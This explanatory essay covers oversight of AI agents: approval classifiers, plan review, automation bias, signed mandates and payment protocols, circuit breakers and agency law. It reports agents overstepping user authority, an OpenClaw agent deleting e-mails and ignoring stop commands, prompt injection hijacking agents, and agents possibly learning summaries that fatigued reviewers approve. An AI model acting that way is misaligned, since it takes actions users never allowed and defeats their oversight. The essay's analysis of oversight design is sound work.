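Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a procedure in which low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. A separate AI model reviews the others, based on the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns the decision to the user.

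Anthropic accurately describes this as delegating approvals. When Mara answered each prompt, she had the right to decide on each message. With an automated check, she instead sets the policy by deciding whom to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. She might, for example, permit the agent to send her payslips only to landlords whose flats she has visited. Her judgement still affects what happens, but she exercises it in advance and over whole classes of action. She is no longer the final decision-maker for a particular message unless the check returns it to her.

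Mara may not have lost much. Someone who approves everything without reading it has formal authority over each action but very little real authority. If she would otherwise act as Anthropic's testers did, a policy she has thought about could give her more control than approving a hundred prompts without reading them.

That argument assumes that she sets the policy. In Claude Code, the company writes the fixed instructions for interpreting actions and judging what the user has authorised, and it supplies more than twenty default rules on what to block. Users can change or add to these rules, but they don't have to write anything to start. Because auto mode is now the default, some people will delegate their approvals without deciding to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose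 between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases of a coding agent overstepping, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. An outsider can often see that an action is dangerous, but the user knows best whether she meant to allow it. The tester study used clearly dangerous commands, so it compared people with the check on recognising danger, which is what the check does best.

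Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check could sensibly handle routine actions and send doubtful ones to a person, but that person may still approve actions they should block. Another group in Yan's study used a model that handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants had far fewer prompts to answer, yet they blocked only about 54% of the actions that went beyond the task.

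### Approving plans

People can also approve larger units of work. Mara's agent might propose to write to eight landlords, offer each up to €1,300, attach no documents and book viewings with those who reply. She can review this plan once, in ordinary language, and if all eight flats are on the wrong side of the city, she can say so before the agent contacts anyone.

The 39% rejection rate suggests that users exercise judgement over plans. It does not show that they notice dangerous steps, because many rejections may have concerned the general direction of the work. Nobody planted a dangerous step in a plan to see whether the testers would find it.

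A plan is also only a forecast of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions. If a landlord asks for payslips before he will arrange a viewing, Mara's agent has to depart from the plan or check with her. Approving the plan protects her only if something makes the agent follow it. The plan then starts to work like a mandate, which grants authority within limits fixed in advance.

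### Forming a view first

People tend to be drawn towards an answer they have already seen, so one remedy is to make them commit to their own first. Mara could write down what she thinks a flat is worth before she reads the agent's valuation. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in a randomised study of 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students.

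Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw its answer before giving their own. The others gave an answer first and could revise it after seeing the system's. The researchers made the system deteriorate without telling the participants. It was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and it was always wrong in the last ten.

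The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who first gave their own answer were right 52% of the time, against 65% for the others. The system was always wrong in this block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was an agreement with the system. The physicians who answered first therefore accepted its wrong answer almost half the time. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate during the session, so some of them had been right and then changed their minds.

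Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. The claim of 96% accuracy may have contributed. If Mara disagrees with an adviser who is supposedly right 24 times out of 25, she has some reason to suspect the mistake is hers.

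The study gives no sign that forming a view first helped, but it does not show harm either. With 24 people in each group and wide variation between them, the gap in the last block could be due to chance. The collapse was also faster than most real malfunctions would be, and the physicians had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording.

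Telling people to trust themselves more would not solve the problem. In the first block, physicians working with the system were right less often than the system alone, so they would have done better by deferring to it more. They needed some way to tell when it was wrong.

### Counterarguments and independent information

An agent could be required to give the best case for each side before asking for approval. The agent in the trial of analysts rarely did this, and with such a rule people would at least see the other option. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that, for consequential steps, the agent offer several alternatives instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

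The same agent would write the cases for and against a flat, so it could describe the low rent in detail and mention the damp in half a sentence. Mara would then think she had heard both sides. A second agent instructed to argue against the flat would help, unless it relied on the first agent's summary.

Independent information is more promising. For the damp flat, it could come from a conversation with the previous tenant. In the physicians' study, people who had formed a first opinion could see that they disagreed with the machine but had no way to settle the disagreement, whereas in a clinic they could have ordered another examination. The log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment is a small example of independent information, because it let people compare the agent's request with a record the agent had not written.

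### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Better prompts may not be enough if using agents gradually makes people worse at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as a machine takes over more of an industrial job, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill matters most.

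Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make the problem worse because the user has to do two jobs at once. While looking for a flat, Mara also has to assess each step, keep track of the plan and anticipate what could go wrong. As she hands over more of the search, she learns less about the market and becomes less able to judge the next request. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

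The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse as a session went on, but their attention might have recovered after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues base their conclusion about the loss of skill over months or years mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI assistance, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. Their conclusion is plausible, but it goes further than the direct evidence on people who supervise agents.

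Some of their proposals are for developers. Software could ask users to record their own view first, group related actions for review, or ask at important moments what evidence would change the user's mind. The organisations that use agents would have to provide breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from a quick approval. They could plant known errors in an agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training.

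Mitchell and colleagues want several of these measures used together, and the physicians' results are a good reason not to rely on the first alone. Planted errors seem especially useful because they show whether people catch mistakes, rather than whether they clicked a button. Anthropic's tester study was in effect a large test of this kind. But Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Users may also dislike software that makes them think harder.

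Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they argue, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long sequence of steps. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. They also dispute the objection that training will make agents reliable enough to need no oversight, because such training often depends on human feedback, which becomes less trustworthy if the people giving it have stopped paying attention. This is a good argument against learning from users' casual approvals, but a weaker one against training on cases that independent experts have examined carefully.

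Many of the proposals also need an employer to carry them out. Nobody will rotate Mara to another task or plant a fake listing to check whether she notices it. She can keep some of her skill by searching for flats herself now and then, and save her attention by having the agent ask her only about money, documents and the lease.

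## Mandates that set limits in advance

Under a mandate, Mara decides what kind of lease she would accept, and her agent decides whether each lease offered is of that kind and whether to sign it. She answers one set of questions instead of a hundred prompts, so she avoids much of the fatigue that weakens approval, but she has to answer them before she has seen any of the leases.

### The parts of a mandate

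A workable mandate for Mara's agent has seven parts.

| Part | Mara's mandate |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A quiet home that she can afford on her salary and live in for at least a year |
| Permitted actions | Search, write to landlords, book viewings, bargain and sign one lease; never send payslips or reveal her highest price |
| Ceilings | Rent of €1,400 a month, deposit of €4,200, commute of 45 minutes |
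| Duration | 30 days, or until the agent signs a lease |
| Escalation | Ask before signing if the rent is above €1,350 or the minimum stay is longer than 12 months; no answer within 24 hours means no |
| Revocation | One message from Mara ends the mandate, and the agent tells every landlord it is dealing with |
| Passing authority on | Other agents may translate letters and check travel times; none may bargain or sign |

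The time limit matters because Mara knows least about the market on the day she writes the mandate. After 30 days she will have seen what €1,400 buys and can set better limits.

Revoking a mandate ends an agent's authority to act for someone, while shutting the agent down ends its operation, and different people can hold the two powers (Ferreira, 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*). Mara can revoke her mandate even if only the provider can stop the program. Because the program might then keep running, revocation has to cancel its ability to sign as well as its permission. The message to landlords is needed because a human agent's apparent authority can outlast his dismissal, and a landlord who hasn't heard about the revocation may likewise keep relying on the software.

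### Three offers

Suppose the agent receives an offer from just one of three landlords. The first, Ms Adler, has a flat on a quiet side street, 35 minutes from Mara's work, for €1,320 a month, with a deposit of €3,960 and a minimum stay of 12 months. Every figure is within the limits and the agent has no need to ask anything, so it signs and sends Mara the lease.

Mr Brandt asks for only €1,250 but wants a tenant who will stay for two years. The agent has to consult Mara, who has 24 hours to decide whether the low rent is worth the longer commitment. If she is on a long flight and can't reply in time, she loses the flat. Treating silence as a refusal protects her from leases she did not choose, but it also means she will miss some she would have wanted.

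Ms Krüger offers a flat 30 minutes away for €1,290 a month, with a deposit of €3,870 and a minimum stay of 12 months. Her lease requires the tenant to hire the furniture for €260 a month. The rent is €110 below the ceiling, but Mara would pay €1,550 a month in total. The offer meets every numerical limit in the mandate without giving her a home she can afford, which was the mandate's purpose.

Mara could rewrite the ceiling as a limit on total monthly cost. This would account for the furniture, but it wouldn't rule out a flat in a building where eight months of roof work is about to start. Since she can't list everything that might go wrong, she also needs to require the agent to ask her about any offer that meets her numerical limits but seems to defeat their purpose. A human agent would have to ask even without this instruction, because he would have no actual authority to sign such a lease.

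### Authenticated delegation

So far, Mara's mandate to her agent is a page of ordinary language. A landlord's system cannot tell whether it is genuine, and only the agent's own good behaviour keeps the agent within it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to address both problems. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard that lets, for example, a calendar application read a traveller's bookings from an airline, and OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is.

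Under their proposal, Mara would log in with an identity provider and register her agent there. She would sign a *delegation token*, a short digital document that refers to her identity and the agent's, sets out what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date or a place to check whether she has revoked it. Before letting the agent act, a rental site would verify the token, which would show that the site was dealing with an AI agent, whose agent it was, and what she had allowed. South and colleagues argue that a landlord who can check real authority this way has less need to rely on appearances.

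The token has to contain Mara's limits in a form that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues separate limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open. They base their proposal on resource limits, which are easier to enforce. A user would write the limits in plain language, a language model would translate them into formal rules, and the user would check the rules before they took effect. In their example, the user allows an agent into the folders about one project but not the financial ones, and the model works out which folders those are. Mara could similarly limit her agent to the letters about flats, so that it couldn't use her e-mail account to resign from her job.

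The translation is the weakest step. A phrase such as "private emails" can mean different things in different settings, so the model may choose the wrong meaning, and Mara may miss the mistake, especially if the rules run to several pages. An attacker could also trick the model into writing broader permissions than she asked for. South and colleagues acknowledge these problems and leave testing the translation to future work. They also acknowledge that some limits depend on the other side, such as a rule that Mara relies on the rental site to enforce.

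### Signed mandates for payments

In September 2025, Google announced a more detailed design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is an open set of rules for purchases made by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two linked documents. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay.

When the buyer is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price. The buyer then sees the final purchase on a *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by conventional software instead of a language model, and signs both mandates. The buyer's signatures provide cryptographic proof that they approved the purchase before it was made.

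A buyer who will be absent at the time of purchase signs *open* mandates in advance. These contain conditions instead of a finished basket, and they name the one agent that may use them. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant's software checks the basket against each condition, and the payment companies check the payment. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

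AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check because the protocol defines conditions for payment amount, total budget, dates and permitted sellers. It has no condition for "near the main stage". Someone would have to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets, or define a new type of condition with an exact procedure for testing it. Such a procedure would be fairly easy to write for Mara's 45-minute commute, but it is hard to see how to write one for "quiet".

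If a merchant's software does not recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as failed. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant can then bring the buyer back to approve the purchase in person. This escalation is sensible because it does not depend on the agent noticing that it should ask.

The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which text planted on a web page or in a message takes control of an agent, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked or careless agent can still choose badly, but the conditions limit the damage. Mara's ceiling of €1,400 means that no lease can cost her more than €1,400 a month, provided the ceiling covers everything she has to pay. A limit on payments alone would protect her less. It could block the €260 a month for Ms Krüger's furniture, but she would still owe the money under the lease.

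None of this is a finished standard. AP2's original roadmap began with purchases where the human is present, and version 0.2 also describes purchases where the human is absent. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for logging in, announced on 28 April that it would develop specifications for agents' purchases. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 and a Mastercard design called Verifiable Intent as a foundation that its members will evaluate and develop further. For agents' authority more generally, IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) proposes standard ways to record an agent's task, its limits and the chain of people and agents behind it. This working draft was due to lapse on 6 August 2026 unless updated or replaced.

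### What a credential leaves out

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that when an agent makes a purchase, banks and regulators will need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Signed mandates could provide all of this information for Ms Krüger's lease. They would show that Mara authorised rents up to €1,400 and that the agent agreed to €1,290, but not that she would have been appalled.

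Bucci and Lu describe this gap in general terms in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. A credential may show that a system can perform a class of actions but omit the purpose and conditions the principal had in mind. The system can then take actions that are technically authorised but contrary to what the principal meant. They add that human delegates used to close the gap by asking for clarification or declining to act, whereas automated systems go as far as their rules permit.

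That contrast is overstated for AI agents, which can read a statement of purpose and often notice when an offer conflicts with it. But an agent can also misinterpret Mara's purpose, or a landlord's message may persuade it to adopt a convenient reading. It seems best to use both kinds of limit, with conventional software enforcing the figures and the agent's reading of the purpose only narrowing what the agent may do. The agent could then refuse or query Ms Krüger's lease because of the purpose, but could never use the purpose to justify paying €1,450.

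### Passing authority from agent to agent

An agent often gives part of its work to other agents. Since nobody can pass on authority they do not have, each agent should have at most the authority of the one before it, and usually less. Computer scientists call this narrowing *attenuation*. The first agent's authority is limited to what the principal may do herself. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) define a user's right to act through an agent on a website so that the agent can never exceed the permissions of her own account. They would also let the site refuse agents that fail a safety standard, but not refuse a visitor merely for being a machine.

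Authority can widen instead if each agent adds a little room. Suppose Mara's agent hires a bargaining agent and raises the €1,400 ceiling by 5% so that the bargaining does not stall over small sums. If the bargaining agent does the same for a specialist in furnished flats, and the specialist does the same for another agent, that last agent can agree to about €1,620. Bucci and Lu warn of such accumulation. They also observe that some systems cannot issue a narrower permission than the one they hold, which tempts people to share their full credentials.

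Narrowing each grant is not enough when a limit applies to a total. Suppose Mara's agent is allowed to sign one lease. If it authorises two assistants to sign one lease each, neither has more authority than the agent had, but Mara can end up with two flats. The agent has to divide the limit among its assistants or make them all check a shared count. AP2 prevents a simpler version of this problem by forbidding an agent to present another open mandate until it has proof that the merchant rejected the previous one. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover passing mandates between agents.

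South and colleagues suggest having the receiving agent restate its authority before it starts. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for data and describes the user's limits in plain language. The accounting agent replies with an exact version of those limits, such as permission to read two named columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This exposes misunderstandings early, but if the first agent gives the approval, the user may never learn how the exact version differs from what she said.

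Revocation also has to reach the end of the chain. Bucci and Lu recommend that systems check authority at each action rather than once at the start, and refuse to act if the check fails. Mara's message may still arrive in the same second that an assistant accepts an offer. Bucci and Lu consider such conflicts in timing unavoidable, so someone has to decide beforehand whether an action already under way will stand.

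### Cases that look alike

Mara's mandate divides offers into those the agent may settle and those it must bring to her. She can base this division only on differences she can recognise. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) works out mathematically what follows from this limitation.

In their model, a person and a machine each have access to some features of a case but not others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she has to treat them alike. For each category, she compares how well she and the machine would each do on average, then either acts herself or hands those cases to the machine without reviewing the results. The designer wants the best results from the person and machine together. The loss in each case is the square of the difference between the action taken and the correct one.

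Suppose Mara must decide how much to offer for a flat. Only she knows whether she has fallen in love with it, and only the agent knows whether the market is slow or busy. The table gives invented figures for four equally likely cases.

| Case | Correct offer | Mara's offer | Agent that is best by itself | Agent built for ordinary flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat, slow market | €1,100 | €1,200 | €1,240 | €1,100 |
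| Ordinary flat, busy market | €1,300 | €1,200 | €1,340 | €1,300 |
| Flat she loves, slow market | €1,380 | €1,380 | €1,240 | €1,100 |
| Flat she loves, busy market | €1,380 | €1,380 | €1,340 | €1,300 |

An agent that has to do well on every flat offers the average of the correct offers in each state of the market. On ordinary flats, its mean squared error is 10,600, against Mara's 10,000. She also does better on flats she loves, so she never uses it. The agent built for ordinary flats makes no mistakes on them, so she gives it only those and handles the others perfectly herself. She therefore does better delegating to this agent, even though its mean squared error across all flats is 21,200, twice the first agent's 10,600.

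Greenwood and colleagues prove that this advantage can be arbitrarily large. They also show that finding the best agent for delegation is computationally hard in general, though efficient methods exist for some broad classes of problem. In their example, users never trust a flight-booking agent with business trips, so the designer can improve it by ignoring those trips and training it for the holidays that people do hand over. People may then use the improved agent differently, which calls for further training. In simulations, repeating this process often produced a good agent but did not always find the best one.

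Handover by category is an assumption of the model, not an observed behaviour. The basic model also assumes that people know how well the agent performs in each category, which real users may not. Handover by category is still plausible for a mandate, because Mara has to describe the cases she is handing over before she has seen them. Ms Adler's and Ms Krüger's flats would both be "a one-year lease under €1,350" to her.

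This is a strong reason to include conditions for escalation. In the model, only the person decides who acts, so a dangerous case that looks ordinary to her goes to the machine. If the agent can return cases, it can use distinctions that she could not see when she wrote the mandate. The agent has read Ms Krüger's lease and found the furniture clause, but whether it brings the clause to Mara depends on what Mara told it to look out for.

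### Vague goals and explicit rules

Vague instructions carry a different risk, because the principal may prefer not to be specific. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people watched a die roll and reported the number, and higher numbers earned them more money. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them.

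How people gave instructions made a large difference to their honesty. One group wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report for each possible roll, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". Another group only set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves and about 75% when they wrote rules, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they used the dial. People who chose the examples from which the machine would learn also cheated more than those who wrote rules.

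The sums were small, and a dial with "profit" at one end may have suggested that profit was an acceptable aim. But any cheating possible with the dial was also possible with the rules. The most likely explanation is that the dial let people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. In later studies, participants gave instructions in their own words, and the language models of the time carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did.

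Mara probably wouldn't write "tell the landlord I earn €500 more than I do", but she might write "do whatever it takes to get the flat", and an agent that inflated her salary would be following that instruction. Explicit rules therefore protect landlords from Mara's instructions, as well as protecting her from the agent. Her list of permitted actions should forbid the agent to tell anyone something it has reason to think is untrue.

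### Whether deciding the rule decides the cases

By setting a mandate, Mara decides the cases in which it leaves the agent no reasonable choice, and the agent decides the rest. One way to tell who decided a case is to imagine two competent, honest agents with the same mandate and the same facts, and ask whether they could reasonably do different things.

The claim holds well for cases that Mara foresaw. Suppose she adds a rule against ground-floor flats because she is afraid of burglars. When a ground-floor flat comes up, any agent would turn it down, and the decision is as much hers as if she had read the listing. The mandate also left the agent little to do beyond checking figures for Ms Adler's flat, at least while that flat was the only offer. If another acceptable flat had been available, Mara's limits would not have determined which one to take, and one agent might have preferred the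 lower rent and another the shorter commute.

Unforeseen cases are harder. A landlord might list a flat as ground-floor although the building stands on a slope and the windows are four metres above the street. Both agents would reject it, so Mara's rule would settle the case without her having judged it. She never considered such a flat and would have liked it. Ms Krüger's lease is a stronger objection to the claim, because one agent might sign based on the figures while another stopped at the furniture clause. Mara had decided nothing about furniture, even though she signed the mandate.

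Someone who chooses to use a mandate accepts the risk of surprises. That is a good reason for her to bear the consequences of a bad decision, but it doesn't mean she made the decision, just as boarding a bus doesn't mean a passenger chose which lane the driver takes.

The dial in the die-rolling studies shows that a mandate can settle cases without precise wording, as long as the principal could foresee what the instruction would lead to. Anyone who turned the dial all the way to profit could guess that the machine would report high numbers. Those participants decided to cheat, even though they never wrote an instruction to cheat.

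By that standard, an instruction such as "handle my inbox" settles very little. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026), a contribution to a European Commission discussion forum, describes a user who gives an agent this instruction for a week. The agent then sends a reply that commits the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement. Valente argues that the user authorised the agent but did not author the decision. The two-agent test explains why this is right, since one careful assistant would accept the meeting, another would decline, and a third would wait until Monday.

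Valente would go further and forbid agents to make contractual commitments on their own, even with their users' consent. That would rule out Ms Adler's lease as well as the careless e-mail, although Mara had settled nearly everything about the lease in advance. A broad instruction is a better reason for concern than the kind of act it covers. Mara could tell the agent to archive newsletters, draft answers to friends, confirm appointments already in her calendar and send nothing else without asking. She would then have decided what happens to most of her messages, and her cousin's invitation would wait until she had read it.

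## Stopping, reversing or ratifying what an agent has done

Mara's mandate cannot cover every possible offer, so she may still need to stop her agent, undo one of its actions, or decide afterwards whether to approve it. She could have four powers to do this, which differ most in what happens if she doesn't use them.

| Power | When Mara can use it | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | While the agent is acting | The agent carries on |
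| Veto | During a fixed wait before the agent acts | The agent acts when the wait ends |
| Reversal | After the action has taken effect | The result stands |
| Ratification | After the agent has reached a provisional agreement | The agreement does not bind her |

Interruption, veto and reversal all depend on the person the agent acts for noticing a problem and responding in time. If she is asleep or on a flight, only ratification keeps her from ending up with something she never chose.

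### Interrupting an action under way

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and to wait for her approval before doing anything. It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but in her main inbox it started deleting e-mails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent.

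The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction to ask first during context compaction, when software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working with it. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted e-mails, while the database describes only an attempt to delete them. Her instruction was just text in the conversation, so compaction could remove it. Her commands to stop also went to the agent, which didn't stop. She succeeded only when she used a method that didn't depend on the agent's response.

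Human agents can also act before a message reaches them. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal's revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. If Mara sends a message dismissing her flat-finder and he signs a lease before it reaches him, he still has authority to sign.

Even people with full access to a system may not know what to stop. Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, used conventional software to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the firm's failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

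In July 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the last one. That server still held an old function that broke a customer's order into many small ones. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function once the customer's order was complete, so when new orders activated the function on 1 August, it kept sending small orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and lost over $460 million.

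Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring program did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already.

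The technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Somebody could have intervened within the forty-five minutes, but the staff spent them looking for the cause while the software kept trading. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would probably have prevented most of the loss.

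### A veto within a waiting period

A waiting period gives Mara time to object before anything has happened. Suppose her agent announces each action and then waits five minutes. She takes ten minutes to respond on average, and her response times follow an exponential distribution, in which quick responses are common and very slow ones are rare. If the wait is w minutes and her mean response time is m, the chance that she responds in time is

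1 − e^(−w/m)

If an agent's action takes effect after a 5-minute wait, and the time until a reviewer looks at it is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes, the chance that she looks in time is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If she also recognises only half of the bad actions she looks at, she stops about 20% of all bad actions.

| Waiting period | Mara responds in time | Bad actions she stops |
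|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 32% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 48% |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | 50% |

Beyond half an hour, more waiting achieves almost nothing, because she still fails to recognise half of the bad actions.

Changing what happens when she doesn't answer has a larger effect. Suppose the agent needs her consent before it acts, and drops the action if she hasn't answered within five minutes. A bad action then goes ahead only if she answers in time but doesn't recognise that it's bad, which happens in about 20% of cases. With the same attention and time limit, she stops 80% of bad actions instead of 20%. But about 61% of good actions also lapse because she answers too late to approve them.

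The exponential distribution probably overstates how often Mara responds in time, because it doesn't account for eight hours of sleep. If a third of the agent's announcements come at night and she misses all of those, she responds in time to only 26% and stops 13% of the bad actions. The calculation also assumes that her quick responses are as good as her slow ones, although someone who reads a lease carefully will take longer to answer. She could catch more bad actions by having the clock run only between eight in the morning and ten at night.

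### Circuit breakers

When a person is too slow to check each action, the system can stop automatically if something unusual happens, giving people time to investigate. Exchanges call this a circuit breaker. It was most clearly useful in the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company's program was designed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", so in effect its mandate had no minimum price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote this description in *The Flash Crash* from the official report by the staffs of two American regulators.

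High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. The sociologist MacKenzie reports in *The Five-Second Pause* that in 14 seconds these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume without adding real buyers, so the company's program, which set its pace by volume, had to sell faster. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1%.

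At that moment an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. MacKenzie explains that the control exists to give human traders time to assess what is happening and buy at bargain prices. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single episode can't prove it. MacKenzie is uneasy that anyone could regard five seconds as ample time to think. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

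The market for individual shares had no common pause, and firms stopped trading at different times. Some systems shut down automatically, and MacKenzie describes people elsewhere pressing a large red stop button on their screens. So many orders disappeared that in some stocks only placeholder prices remained. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been trading at about $40, sold for one cent. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser, compares the result to a stadium where half the people stand and half sit, so that many cannot see. The SEC later approved a trial of shared pauses in any covered stock whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

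Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If Mara halts her agent after it has given notice on her current flat but before it has found another, she may be worse off than if she had let it finish. A good stopping procedure therefore has to specify what state the agent should leave things in.

### Which agents' actions can be slowed

An AI agent could have a circuit breaker too. Ordinary software outside the model would count the agent's actions and halt it when a total or a rate passes a limit. If Yue's e-mail provider had paused the agent after 20 deletions in a minute, she would have had time to reach her computer. The agent could not have lost this rule, because the rule would never have been part of the conversation. Mara might have her agent halt after it writes to ten landlords in an hour.

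A breaker of this kind works only on things that software can count. It would catch a rapid series of deletions, but not Ms Krüger's lease with the compulsory furniture, because that was a single action at a normal speed.

Slowing an agent is easy when an hour's delay does little harm, as with deleting files, publishing a notice or paying a bill due next week. But software that blocks a cyberattack or brakes a car cannot wait for someone to answer a message, because the delay would cause the harm it is meant to prevent. People therefore have to decide beforehand what limits to set and what the system should do when its confidence is low.

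Many actions fall in between, because waiting is a disadvantage only if others don't wait. If Mara's agent pauses for an hour before accepting a flat, a faster agent may take it. A rental site could remove this disadvantage by holding every acceptance for an hour, much as an exchange halts all trading in a stock at once.

MacKenzie draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that systems are inherently dangerous when they are both complex and tightly coupled. People need time to work out what has gone wrong in a complex system, and they don't have it if the system is also tightly coupled. A shared delay loosens the coupling but doesn't make the system easier to understand.

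### Reversing an action afterwards

After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the sales at one cent and the purchases at $99,999.99 as obviously erroneous. This seems sensible, though it disappointed traders who had spotted a bargain and bought. Reversing a deal takes something away from the other party, who may have done nothing wrong. It also requires someone with the power to order it, and Mara has no exchange to appeal to if her agent rents the wrong flat.

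Some effects of an agent's actions are easy to undo, such as deleting an e-mail that the user can restore from the bin. Others are only partly reversible. A landlord can return the user's deposit, but that won't bring back the flat she turned down in favour of his. She can't take back information he has already seen, such as her salary.

Other people also start to rely on what an agent has done. A landlord who thinks he has found a tenant will take down the listing and turn others away. Under the Restatement, a person can be liable for others' losses if she knows they believe a deal is on her behalf and may act on that belief, and she does not take reasonable steps to correct it. So if Mara discovers a lease she never authorised, she should write to the landlord that day.

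A better approach is to make the agent's actions reversible from the start. The agent can move e-mails to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, and choose viewings that she can cancel without charge. This gives her longer to respond, but she still has to notice the mistake. If she only notices after six weeks that an important e-mail is missing, it will already have been deleted from the bin.

### Ratification in agency law

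In agency law, a principal can ratify an act that someone did in her name without authority. The American Law Institute defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if an agent had done it with actual authority. Suppose Mara's human flat-finder signs a lease for her at €1,450, above her €1,400 limit. If the landlord knew the limit, apparent authority can't bind her to the lease, but she can still ratify it if she wants the flat.

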